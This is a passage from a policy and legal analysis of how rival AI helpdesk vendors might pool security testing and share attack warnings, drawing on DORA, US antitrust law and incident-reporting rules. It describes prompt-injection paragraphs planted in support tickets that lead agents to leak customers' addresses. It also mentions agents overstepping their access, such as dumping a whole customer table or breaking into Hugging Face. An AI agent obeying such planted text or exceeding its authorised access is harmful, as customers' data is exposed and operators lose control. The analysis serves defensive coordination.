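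SAFA is not known to have launched by early December 2026, but a separate arrangement has moved faster. On 29 September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories are to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could give SAFA's founders a way to do some of its work with Meta taking part. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed that, by the end of the month, they would each have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of their models. They also agreed to announce a process for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

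Each company would hire its own auditor. The published milestones don't require an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw at one signatory to tell the other five, and they don't mention testing the companies' agents together. A helpdesk vendor that rents its model from one of the six may eventually get a more carefully monitored model through the accord, but the accord gives it no way to find out what that model does with a ticket that a competitor's agent has already edited.

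## Pooled testing in European finance: rival banks test a shared supplier

Vendors who want to test live systems together can use European finance as a model, since EU law lets competing banks run supervised test attacks on a shared supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), has applied since 17 January 2025 to most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms. Its definition of digital services is broad enough to include a helpdesk agent that a bank rents, although the EU did not write the law for AI agents.

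The largest financial firms must run a threat-led penetration test at least once every three years. Hired testers study who might attack the firm, then use those attackers' methods against the live systems behind essential functions such as payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which closely follows TIBER-EU, an older testing framework from the European Central Bank (ECB). A pooled test is a single exercise that covers a supplier on behalf of several of its customers.

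### When banks may pool a test

Suppose three rival banks rent vendor A's helpdesk agent and let it block lost cards and answer questions about payments. If the banks classify this work as critical, their tests may have to include A. Each bank could test A separately, but its testers would be breaking into servers that also hold the furniture shop's tickets. The shop is not a financial firm and never agreed to take part.

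DORA allows pooling only in situations like this one, where A's part in an ordinary test would be likely to harm the service, security or confidentiality of customers outside the financial sector. A and the banks must also agree in writing. Saving money is not a sufficient reason, so if A kept the banks' data on separate servers, the banks might have no grounds for pooling, even though three attacks would cost more than one and disturb A's staff three times.

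A supplier can refuse pooled testing but cannot easily refuse testing altogether, because a bank's contract for a critical service must oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's tests and cooperate fully. DORA sets no maximum size for a pool and requires only that the number of firms suit the complexity of the services.

### A pooled test, step by step

1. An authority notifies a bank that it must run a test. The bank proposes a pool, and its authority contacts those of the other banks to assess whether one is feasible.
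2. The authorities choose one bank to direct the test. That bank's authority normally leads, and the others observe or send a test manager.
3. Each bank sets up a small control team and assesses its own risks, while the directing bank also assesses the risks of involving several firms at once. Each bank submits a project plan and a code name within three months of its notification, and a description of the test's scope within six.
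4. A signs a contract with an outside tester.
5. An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying likely attackers. The banks then choose at least three scenarios, and at least one must involve A's own systems.
6. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report every week. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a hint or a login.
7. The control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack and the defenders within ten, and the two groups replay the attack together.
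8. Each bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan, and the lead authority issues an attestation.

Each bank in a pool must complete every step itself unless the lead authority decides otherwise. Pooled testing therefore spares the supplier repeated simulated attacks but saves the banks less paperwork than one might expect.

The process is also slow. Six months of preparation, four weeks of research, the minimum 12-week attack, ten weeks for reports and eight weeks for the repair plan add up to about 60 weeks, not counting the time the authorities take to approve documents. A vendor may replace the model behind its agent several times in that period, so Gray Swan's competitions are better than a pooled test for finding out which planted paragraphs currently work. A pooled test is better suited to lasting weaknesses, such as flaws in how a supplier stores its customers'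 access tokens. A red team with 12 weeks and permission to attack Salesloft's cloud might have found the attackers' route to the Drift tokens.

### Who hires the tester, and what the supplier may hold back

In a pooled test, the supplier may hire the tester directly, as the bank does in an ordinary test, while the directing bank decides what the tester does. A can then protect the furniture shop by writing confidentiality terms for the shop's records into the contract. But A also becomes the paying client in a test that embarrasses it if the tester succeeds, and a tester who hopes for more work from A has a reason to go easy.

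The rules on testers reduce this risk. An outside red team needs professional indemnity insurance, five references, a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. The authority can stop the hiring of a team that falls short, though the rules allow exceptions if the bank offsets the risk. The bank's control team must check these credentials before the contract is signed, but the European Commission does not explain how that check works when the supplier signs the contract.

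A has no general right to withhold information from the test. DORA lets a bank and its supplier agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights, but that provision concerns audits and monitoring. The agreed scope is A's main protection during the test. The test plan lists forbidden techniques, and the testers may not attack systems outside the scope or disclose results without permission. The authority can also ask for reports that leave out sensitive information, which includes intellectual property, personal data and details that would readily help an attacker. Only the authority can make this request, so A cannot insist on it.

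### Who sees the findings

The testers' report goes to the control team, which passes it to the defenders and the authority's test managers. The defenders' report goes back to the testers the same way. The authority then receives the summary and the repair plans.

The rules don't settle whether one bank in the pool may read what the testers found inside another. Suppose the testers discover that A keeps all three banks' tokens in one poorly protected place, and that staff at one bank approve whatever the agent asks. All three banks need to know about the tokens, but only the bank concerned needs the finding about its staff, which its rivals could use against it. The banks would benefit from agreeing beforehand on a shared report about A and a private one for each bank. The ECB (2025) wants TIBER-EU to encourage information sharing and the joint analysis of test results, but the testing rules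 leave the terms to the participants.

They also don't require the pool to warn A's other customers. The furniture shop's data may be the reason the banks were allowed to pool, yet the shop has no right to be told that its tokens are in the same poorly protected place. Another bank that uses A might be told, because contracts for critical services must require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect those services.

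Supervisors can reach more of a supplier's customers than a testing pool can. *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026) reports that EU supervisors have directly overseen 19 critical technology suppliers since January 2026. After an inspection they make recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain its refusal. National authorities then tell the supplier's financial clients about the risks and, as a last resort, can order them to stop using the service. If A were one of these suppliers, every bank that used it would learn of the risks, whether or not it had joined a pool.

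The EU supervisors also share information on critical suppliers with their British counterparts. The information is confidential, and the recipients may use it only for supervision, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has a similar permitted-use limit, but its parties compete for customers.

### What the authority certifies

The attestation confirms that the banks ran the test according to the rules. It gives the dates, the length of the attack, the functions the testers were meant to cover and any they did not reach. It also names the other financial firms and the suppliers that took part. It does not have to include the result, so a bank breached on the first day can receive the same attestation as one that resisted the attack for 12 weeks.

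The attestation is meant to let authorities in different countries accept the same test, so that a bank operating in several of them need not repeat it. The European Parliament and Council warn that it is not an endorsement of a firm's security. A would mislead the furniture shop if it presented the attestation as a pass. The attestation also has no score, which is useful for rivals because none of them gets a ranking to advertise.

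### Pooled and joint tests

DORA's testing standards also provide for a joint test, which sounds similar but is meant for firms that share technology within a corporate group.

| | Pooled test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Financial firms that use the same outside supplier, including competitors | Firms in one group that share systems, or firms that use the same supplier inside a group |
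| Reason | Separate tests would be likely to harm the supplier's other customers | One test costs less and is as effective |
| Supplier's consent | Written agreement | No special rule |
| Tester | Outside tester, whom the supplier may hire directly | Usual rules, which let some firms use their own staff |
| Direction | One firm, chosen by the authorities | One firm, chosen by the authorities |

Authorities must prefer a joint test by sister companies to separate tests where it saves money without weakening the exercise. The law permits rivals to run a pooled test but does not tell authorities to prefer one. Vendors A, B and C have different owners, so only the pooled model fits them. Their shared supplier would be the database company or the developer of a model they all rent.

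### The few who know and the many who don't

The test is secret from most of the people it involves.

| Role | Who fills it | Knows about the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few senior staff at each bank, and sometimes at the supplier | Yes |
| Intelligence provider | An outside firm that studies likely attackers | Yes |
| Red team | The testers | Yes |
| Blue team | Security staff who defend the banks and the supplier | Not until the attack phase ends |
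| Test managers | Staff of the authority | Yes |

Defenders who expected an attack would watch more closely than usual, so the test would overstate how good they are. The control team therefore has to be as small as possible, and even the defenders' managers may not know about the test.

Secrecy matters more when rivals share the result. If one bank's defenders heard about the test, that bank would seem stronger than its competitors without deserving to. If A's security staff heard, they could spoil the test for all three banks, because they protect the system the banks share. Each additional bank adds people who could leak the test, which is one argument for a small pool.

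The division also creates a danger that the control team will mistake a real intrusion for the test. Suppose A's security staff notice the testers and, believing the attack is real, start revoking tokens and drafting a warning to every customer, as Salesforce and Salesloft did with Drift. The control team must hear of the detection and may hold back the response, because A would lose customers over a false alarm. But a real intruder could break in during the same 12 weeks, and the control team might then stop staff from responding to a real attack. OpenAI's on-call staff made a comparable mistake in June 2026, when they let a test continue after an alert about their agents. In a pooled test, the control team should compare every detection with the testers' record of what they did that day before it tells anyone to stand down.

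The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same bank during the test, so that the test remains a learning exercise. This separation is much weaker than the one between NASA and the aviation regulator, because the bank's supervisor still receives its findings and repair plan, with the bank named, and the rules offer no waiver of penalties in return.

### What banks may tell one another between tests

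Article 45 of DORA permits financial firms to exchange information about cyber threats at any time, including indicators of compromise, attackers' methods, security alerts and configuration tools. In the Drift case, that would have covered Google's list of network addresses and Okta's restrictions on where a token could be used. The wording of a planted paragraph would probably count as an attacker's method.

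Firms must meet several conditions:

- The exchange must aim to strengthen their resilience, for example by stopping a threat from spreading.
- It must take place within a trusted community of financial firms.
- The members need rules of conduct that protect business secrets and personal data and respect competition policy.
- The arrangement must set conditions for joining and, where appropriate, define the part that authorities and suppliers play.
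- Each firm must tell its supervisor when it joins or leaves.

Suppliers are not automatically members of such a group. The three banks could discuss a weakness in A's agent without A, which makes it easier to speak openly but delays the repair if nobody tells A. It would be safer to include A only for warnings about its own product. Article 45 also covers threats rather than failures in general, so it is less clear that a bank could rely on it to describe an agent that disclosed salaries in a chat with no attacker involved.

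The European Parliament and Council thought Article 45 was necessary because firms had held back useful information, unsure what data protection, antitrust and liability rules allowed. The article makes clear that firms may share information in principle, but they must comply with existing data and competition rules and it does not protect them from lawsuits, so a bank's lawyer would still have to check each kind of message.

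One such exchange, CIISI-EU, already operates across borders. Peter Storgaard of Denmark's central bank, writing in the same magazine as Tuominen, says the exchange increasingly helps firms and authorities follow threats and coordinate their responses. He gives no figures for how much its members share or how quickly.

### The first round of tests

By March 2026 the ECB, which manages the tests of the largest euro-area banks, had notified more than 80 banking groups, and the first three-year cycle had begun. Tuominen, who sits on the ECB's Supervisory Board, does not describe any completed test or mention a pooled one. This omission is weak evidence against pooled testing, because participants keep tests secret and send the findings to authorities rather than the public.

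These banks have also had little time to finish the tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which tells them how to carry out the tests, appeared on 21 November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). A bank that received its notice that day and needed the full 60 weeks would finish in mid-January 2027.

Supervisors have named several obstacles that would affect a pool:

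- Some banks are behind in renegotiating contracts with their suppliers. Until a contract includes the duty to cooperate, a supplier has less reason to accept a test.
- Santa Purgaile of the Bank of Latvia, in the same magazine, says that many firms struggled to keep registers of their suppliers and map their dependencies. Banks can't form a pool until they know who uses the same supplier and for what.
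- The ECB noted in September 2024 that guiding such tests requires skills that supervisors do not usually have.

Even a well-run test would miss most of what goes wrong. Banks attributed 38 per cent of the major incidents they reported in 2025 to changes in their own technology, and a red team looks for ways to break in rather than for botched updates. Sikder (2026) reports in *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread Across* that cyber incidents made up only about 10 per cent of the failures across EU finance in the first annual overview. Deliberate attacks may still do disproportionate harm, but banks that pooled only their attack findings would learn nothing about the more common kind of failure.

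### From cloud suppliers to AI agents

This system's closest link to AI agents is its list of critical suppliers, which has included Google Cloud's European business since November 2025. Google also sells AI models and agents. In the magazine that carried Tuominen's article, Nathaly Rey of Google Cloud writes that agentic AI gives attackers more targets, and she advises financial firms to harden their data systems and restrict access. Her advice is sound but concerns the customer's side of the connection, while a pooled test would also examine the supplier's. Neither article describes a test of an AI agent.

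DORA's procedure would not prevent a pooled test of an AI agent. If the three banks counted vendor A's agent as part of a critical function, the testers could plant a paragraph in a live support ticket and see whether the agent revealed other customers' details. The paragraph could also spread to B's and C's agents through a shared customer record, although neither vendor had agreed to take part. The rules forbid testers to include outside systems without authorisation, so the banks would have to either bring B and C into the test or keep the planted text in records that only A's agent could open.

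Cleaning up would be harder too. Testers must remove any malware and hidden access they installed, and securely delete the passwords they collected. A planted paragraph can survive in summaries, chat messages and agent traces after the testers delete the original ticket. They could put a unique phrase in each paragraph and search for it when the attack ends, but an agent might have dropped the phrase when rewording the text. A safer paragraph would ask only for invented information, such as a fictitious customer's details, so that any copy the testers missed could do little harm.

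## What the law protects, forbids and requires

Article 45 of DORA allows European banks to warn one another about attacks, but no law was written specifically for vendors A, B and C. In the United States, antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on and tell one another. A 2015 law protects some cybersecurity warnings, while contracts and other laws require vendors to keep customers' data confidential. Firms are also legally required to report certain incidents.

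### How a US court would judge the exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, meaning no justification can make them lawful. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

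A court usually applies the rule of reason in steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants can then point to a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

If A sends B and C the planted paragraph and all three add it to their filters, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm. The three agents still compete on price and features, and each is harder to attack. The legal risk comes from what else the vendors share or agree on.

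| What the vendors do | Why a court might object | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| A tells B what the shop pays | Rivals who know each other's prices can stop undercutting one another | Leave out prices and contract terms |
| A sends B a list of every client that received the paragraph | The three could use customer lists to divide the market | A alerts its own clients, who decide whether to tell B |
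| A tells B which refund features it will release in spring | B may adjust its own plans instead of competing | Describe the current weakness and defence only |
| All three agree to withhold automatic refunds until each agent passes a test | The agreement limits what customers can buy | Each vendor sees the results and decides alone |
| The three refuse to share warnings with a fourth vendor, D | D may lose clients because its agent is easier to attack | Publish entry conditions that any vendor can meet |

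An agreement can be unlawful even if its stated purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An unnamed contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason agencies shouldn't trade competition for safety. Instead of arguing that sharing the paragraph makes the public safer, A would therefore do better to argue that it gives customers three stronger competing products.

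A neutral host does not remove the antitrust risk either. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling by a federal appeals court that revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels. The hotels allegedly gave current, non-public prices and occupancy data to the same pricing software, knowing that their competitors did too. A host that passes on attack texts is in a very different position, but it should not request the value of the affected contract on its reporting form.

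Joint embargoes are harder to classify. While A, B and C keep quiet about a flaw, the shop may renew a contract it would have dropped if it had known about the flaw. An embargo of a few weeks, with a fixed end and a repair under way, is probably much easier to defend than open-ended silence.

### The missing guidelines

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share federal antitrust enforcement, issued a joint statement to reassure companies that wanted to warn one another about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. The agencies also warned firms not to use such exchanges as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets, the National Law Review reports.

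The statement described the agencies' view of the law and did not change the law itself. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that it gave companies no safe harbour. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, added that it did not affect their liability under privacy laws.

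The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors contained broader advice, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. He was chairman by 23 February 2026, when the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. In the FTC announcement, he said the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies' questions covered information and data sharing, and comments were due by 24 April.

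The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security. RAND and several others made similar requests, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. However, Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and named information-sharing arrangements as an area that needs attention. Federal guidance would not stop those states from bringing their own cases.

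By early December 2026 the agencies were not known to have published any new guidance in response to the request. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI threats. He also said that any leading laboratory with a concern could have a meeting and that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish-language Bloomberg report. Several of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors were still asking for guidance on 17 November.

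### Does uncertainty deter cooperation?

Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival directly, and that the cost of legal review burdens small firms most. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that the Forum's members had to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead suggests that similar fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination.

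The companies have reason to emphasise legal obstacles, since an exemption would benefit them, but they don't all agree that they need one. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The writers of the Just Security article also have a stake, because they developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a current bill.

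Opponents fear that an exemption would protect the largest firms. Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned firms write the rules under an antitrust waiver. One of the Chamber's contributors pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

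Much of this dispute concerns agreements to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for coordinated pacing of AI development, and within days subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such agreements as limits on output or innovation. The argument for an exemption is weaker for exchanging attack texts, because enforcers already consider that acceptable when firms design the exchange properly. But the lawsuit supports Just Security's point that a favorable agency statement can't stop private plaintiffs. They can claim three times their losses, so even a weak case can frighten a small vendor.

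Some options suit A, B and C better than they suit the large laboratories. Just Security notes that official reviews of a proposed collaboration often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, but a standing programme could go through review before it starts. If the vendors put their joint testing in a written agreement, they might also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead explains that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The Act guarantees that qualifying ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

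The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which the Law Reform Institute supports, would do little for a helpdesk vendor. Two senators and two representatives introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Just Security lists its six covered risks, which include weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A criminal's attack through text planted in a furniture shop's helpdesk tickets would probably fall outside all six. Companies would also have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk, and they would have to limit other uses of the information they received.

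### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a narrow exemption that allows private firms to share cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, even where another US law would forbid it. Sharing that follows the Act's terms does not violate antitrust law, and courts must dismiss lawsuits over it, including those from private plaintiffs.

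A cyber-threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify certain things. They include:

- an attacker's probing of a system
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- the vulnerability itself
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into helping the attacker
- malicious remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- other attributes of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing them

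A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter rule.

Before sharing, a firm must remove, by review or with a technical tool, any information that it knows is personal and that does not directly relate to the threat. The recipient must obey any lawful restriction the sender places on its use, so A could attach a permitted-use limit like the one in the Forum's agreement. Congress also stated that the Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

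The protection covers the act of sharing, so if A's carelessness let the addresses out, the shop can still sue over the leak.

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until the 11th. Congress originally set it to expire on 30 September 2025 and has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

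Government funding runs out on the same day as the Act, and lawmakers had not agreed on spending totals when Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* appeared. Another temporary funding law could extend the Act again. If Congress does nothing, the Act will still protect warnings sent before the deadline. For warnings sent from the 12th on, A could rely only on the 2014 statement and the ordinary rule of reason.

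### Three items tested against the Act

Suppose A wants to send B a network address from which a thief used a stolen token, the planted paragraph, and the complete trace of an agent that did more than anyone asked.

| Item | Does the Act protect sharing it? | What A must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious network address | Almost certainly | Names of customers whose records the thief read |
| Prompt injection text | Probably, if it aims at unauthorised access or disclosure | Any real customer named in the text, unless the detail is directly related to the threat |
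| Full trace of an agent exceeding its instructions | Doubtful as a whole, though parts may qualify | Customers' messages and anything else unnecessary to describe the weakness |

An address is the kind of information Congress had in mind. The twenty addresses from the Drift breach would have qualified if the sender wanted to help others protect their systems.

The planted paragraph fits as a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability. It fits less well as a method of tricking a legitimate user, because it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a user. A plaintiff's lawyer might also argue that there is no flaw to exploit, quoting the vendors who told researchers that such behaviour was intended. That argument is weak when the text tells an agent to send out customers' addresses, but stronger when the text only makes the agent insult people. Felstead sees some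 merit in reading the Act to cover research shared between AI laboratories, but would still add an explicit exemption. Just Security says the Act is limited to traditional cybersecurity and does not cover the new AI risks.

The trace is the hardest item. Suppose B's agent looks up one order and copies the whole customer table into the team chat, with no outsider involved. The Act defines a threat in terms of an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its information. It is hard to say who made such an effort here, because the agent used a valid token and B's staff intended no harm. A case like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face fits the definition better, because the agents had no permission to enter. In both cases the vendor could share a short description of the weakness, for instance that B's token covered the whole table. The rest of the trace would probably not be "necessary"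 to identify a threat or weakness, so the Act would not protect sharing it.

### What stops a vendor from handing over a trace

Customer contracts are usually the first obstacle. If A sends B a trace containing the shop's tickets, the shop can normally claim a breach of confidentiality, even if the trace helps B protect the same shop. A can avoid this by including a clause when the shop signs up that lets A share attack texts and redacted extracts with other vendors for security purposes. Renegotiating during an incident would delay the warning too long.

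The trace also contains A's secrets, including its standing instructions to the model and the names of its internal tools. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so A could lose that protection if it sends the full trace to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement. B also has a reason to refuse the full trace, because A may accuse B of copying if B later releases a similar feature. Cutting the standing instructions out of the extract protects both companies.

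A US vendor that removes only the personal details the 2015 Act requires may still break the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a helpdesk vendor usually handles personal data on the shop's documented instructions. If A sends B the trace without such an instruction, A becomes responsible in its own right for that disclosure and needs a legal basis for it. Removing customers' names may not be enough, since a delivery date and an unusual sofa could identify someone in a small town. A could report that fifty addresses leaked without listing them, and replace the details of the order with invented ones.

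In a US lawsuit, discovery can reach the copies held by A, B or an exchange. Involving lawyers does not guarantee secrecy. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs Mandiant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had retained the firm. The bank had distributed the report to about fifty employees and four regulators. A should therefore send its rivals a short factual notice with the wording of the attack, the time and the safeguard that failed, and keep its lawyers' assessment of who was at fault in a separate document. The notice could still end up in court, but it would add little to the logs. The same applies to a report to SAFE, which has no safe harbour.

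### Laws that require a report

Most of the new laws on AI incidents apply to developers of frontier models.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose a systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, since August 2025 |
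| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Serious incidents, as above | National market surveillance authorities | At most 15 days, and less for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | No; the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
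| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| US cyber-incident reporting law of 2022 | Larger companies, and some smaller ones, in 16 critical sectors | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No, likely from early 2027 |
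| GDPR | The organisation that decides how the data is used, such as the shop | Personal data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach | Yes, since 2018 |

The details of the 2022 law come from the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Illinois also has a frontier law aimed at the same small group of developers.

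A, B and C rent their models, so the frontier laws would not require them to report anything. An ordinary helpdesk agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. But a vendor with European customers must already tell its client about a data breach without undue delay, so that the client can meet the 72-hour deadline. The 2022 law may also apply if a vendor is large enough, because the critical sectors include information technology and commercial services.

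Even for frontier developers, many incidents would go unreported. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably excludes a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. None of these laws requires a developer to tell its competitors, so a regulator may learn about a dangerous paragraph weeks before the vendor whose agent reads it next.

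### How a warning can start the clock

Many reporting deadlines run from when a firm learns of an incident or reasonably believes that one has happened, so a warning from a rival can trigger them. Suppose A sends B the planted paragraph on Monday. B searches its traces and finds at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that its agent sent fifty addresses to a stranger. B tells the shop at 3 p.m. that day. If the GDPR covers the shop and the leak puts customers at risk, the shop normally has until 3 p.m. on Friday to notify the data protection authority. Without A's message, the notification period might not have begun for months.

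The warning helps the customers, but it leaves B with a deadline, a possible fine and an angry client, which is the deterrent that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. The 2015 Act creates no duty to share a warning or act on one, but other laws still apply to whatever the recipient finds. B would also find it hard to justify ignoring the message. Justice Department guidance of 3 December 2026 tells companies to have controls that detect AI problems quickly and to fix them (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A dated email from A would show when B could have started looking.

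If A writes to B that it "believes" customers' data has leaked, a regulator can use that sentence as evidence of when A knew. A should therefore check its own reporting duties before it sends the warning, or at the latest when it sends it, but should not delay sharing the wording of the attack while lawyers decide whether the event counts as a breach.

A confidentiality label cannot postpone a legal duty. If A marks its warning TLP:RED and B then finds a breach, B must still tell the shop. The vendors' agreement should state that any member may make a legally required report, and that the report will leave out the name of the rival who sent the warning unless the law requires that name.

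## What the cases share, and a programme for three rival vendors

In the exchanges and tests described so far, the organisers had to settle the same practical questions, including who receives a report and what the recipient may do with it. In the tables below, "Not published" means that the organisers' public accounts do not cover the point.

| Scheme or test | Who receives information | What triggers it | Deadline | Who sees identities |
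|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | The exchange, affected organisations and exposed customers | Unauthorised access, a confidentiality breach, continued probing, some near misses | 72 hours for exposed customers, four business days for the exchange | The exchange at first |
| NASA's aviation reports | NASA, then the public | An unsafe situation or rule violation | Ten days, to qualify for the penalty waiver | NASA, until it returns the pilot's name |
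| Frontier Model Forum | Six member firms | A member's decision to share a flaw, threat or dangerous capability | Not published | Not published |
| MITRE's exchange | MITRE, then trusted contributors | A voluntary report of an attack or accident | Not published | MITRE |
| DORA pooled test | The banks' control teams, the defenders and the authorities | An authority's notice | Four weeks after the attack for the testers' report, ten for the defenders' | Participants and authorities |
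| Gray Swan's Arena | Partner laboratories and two government institutes | A scheduled competition | Three weeks per round | Everyone, once the results appear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The other company, then the public | A one-off agreement | Not published | Everyone |

| Scheme or test | Permitted uses | Legal protection | What becomes public | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
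| SAFE draft | Not published | None | A factual report within 30 days, where appropriate | None, as it is still a draft |
| NASA's aviation reports | Open to all once NASA has removed names | No fine or suspension for inadvertent violations | A database and a bulletin | Over a million reports, no reporter exposed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nine safety and security purposes | Terms written to comply with antitrust law | General statements | Members' own claims, without figures |
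| MITRE's exchange | Not published | Anonymity only | Attack techniques and case studies | No count of reports |
| DORA pooled test | Mostly left to the participants | A legal basis for the test, but no waiver of penalties | Nothing required | No completed pooled test made public |
| Gray Swan's Arena | Not published | Not published | Success rates and 95 attacks | 8,648 successful attacks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Not published | Each company's permission to test | Two reports | Published findings, but no known repeat |

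The evidence that these programmes work is thin in every case. Gray Swan can count attacks, but the count does not show that anyone repaired an agent. NASA has received a million reports, according to TinyFish, which suggests that pilots trust the system but does not show how many accidents it prevented. None of the AI exchanges has published a case in which one company's private warning stopped a breach at another.

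### Where the designs differ

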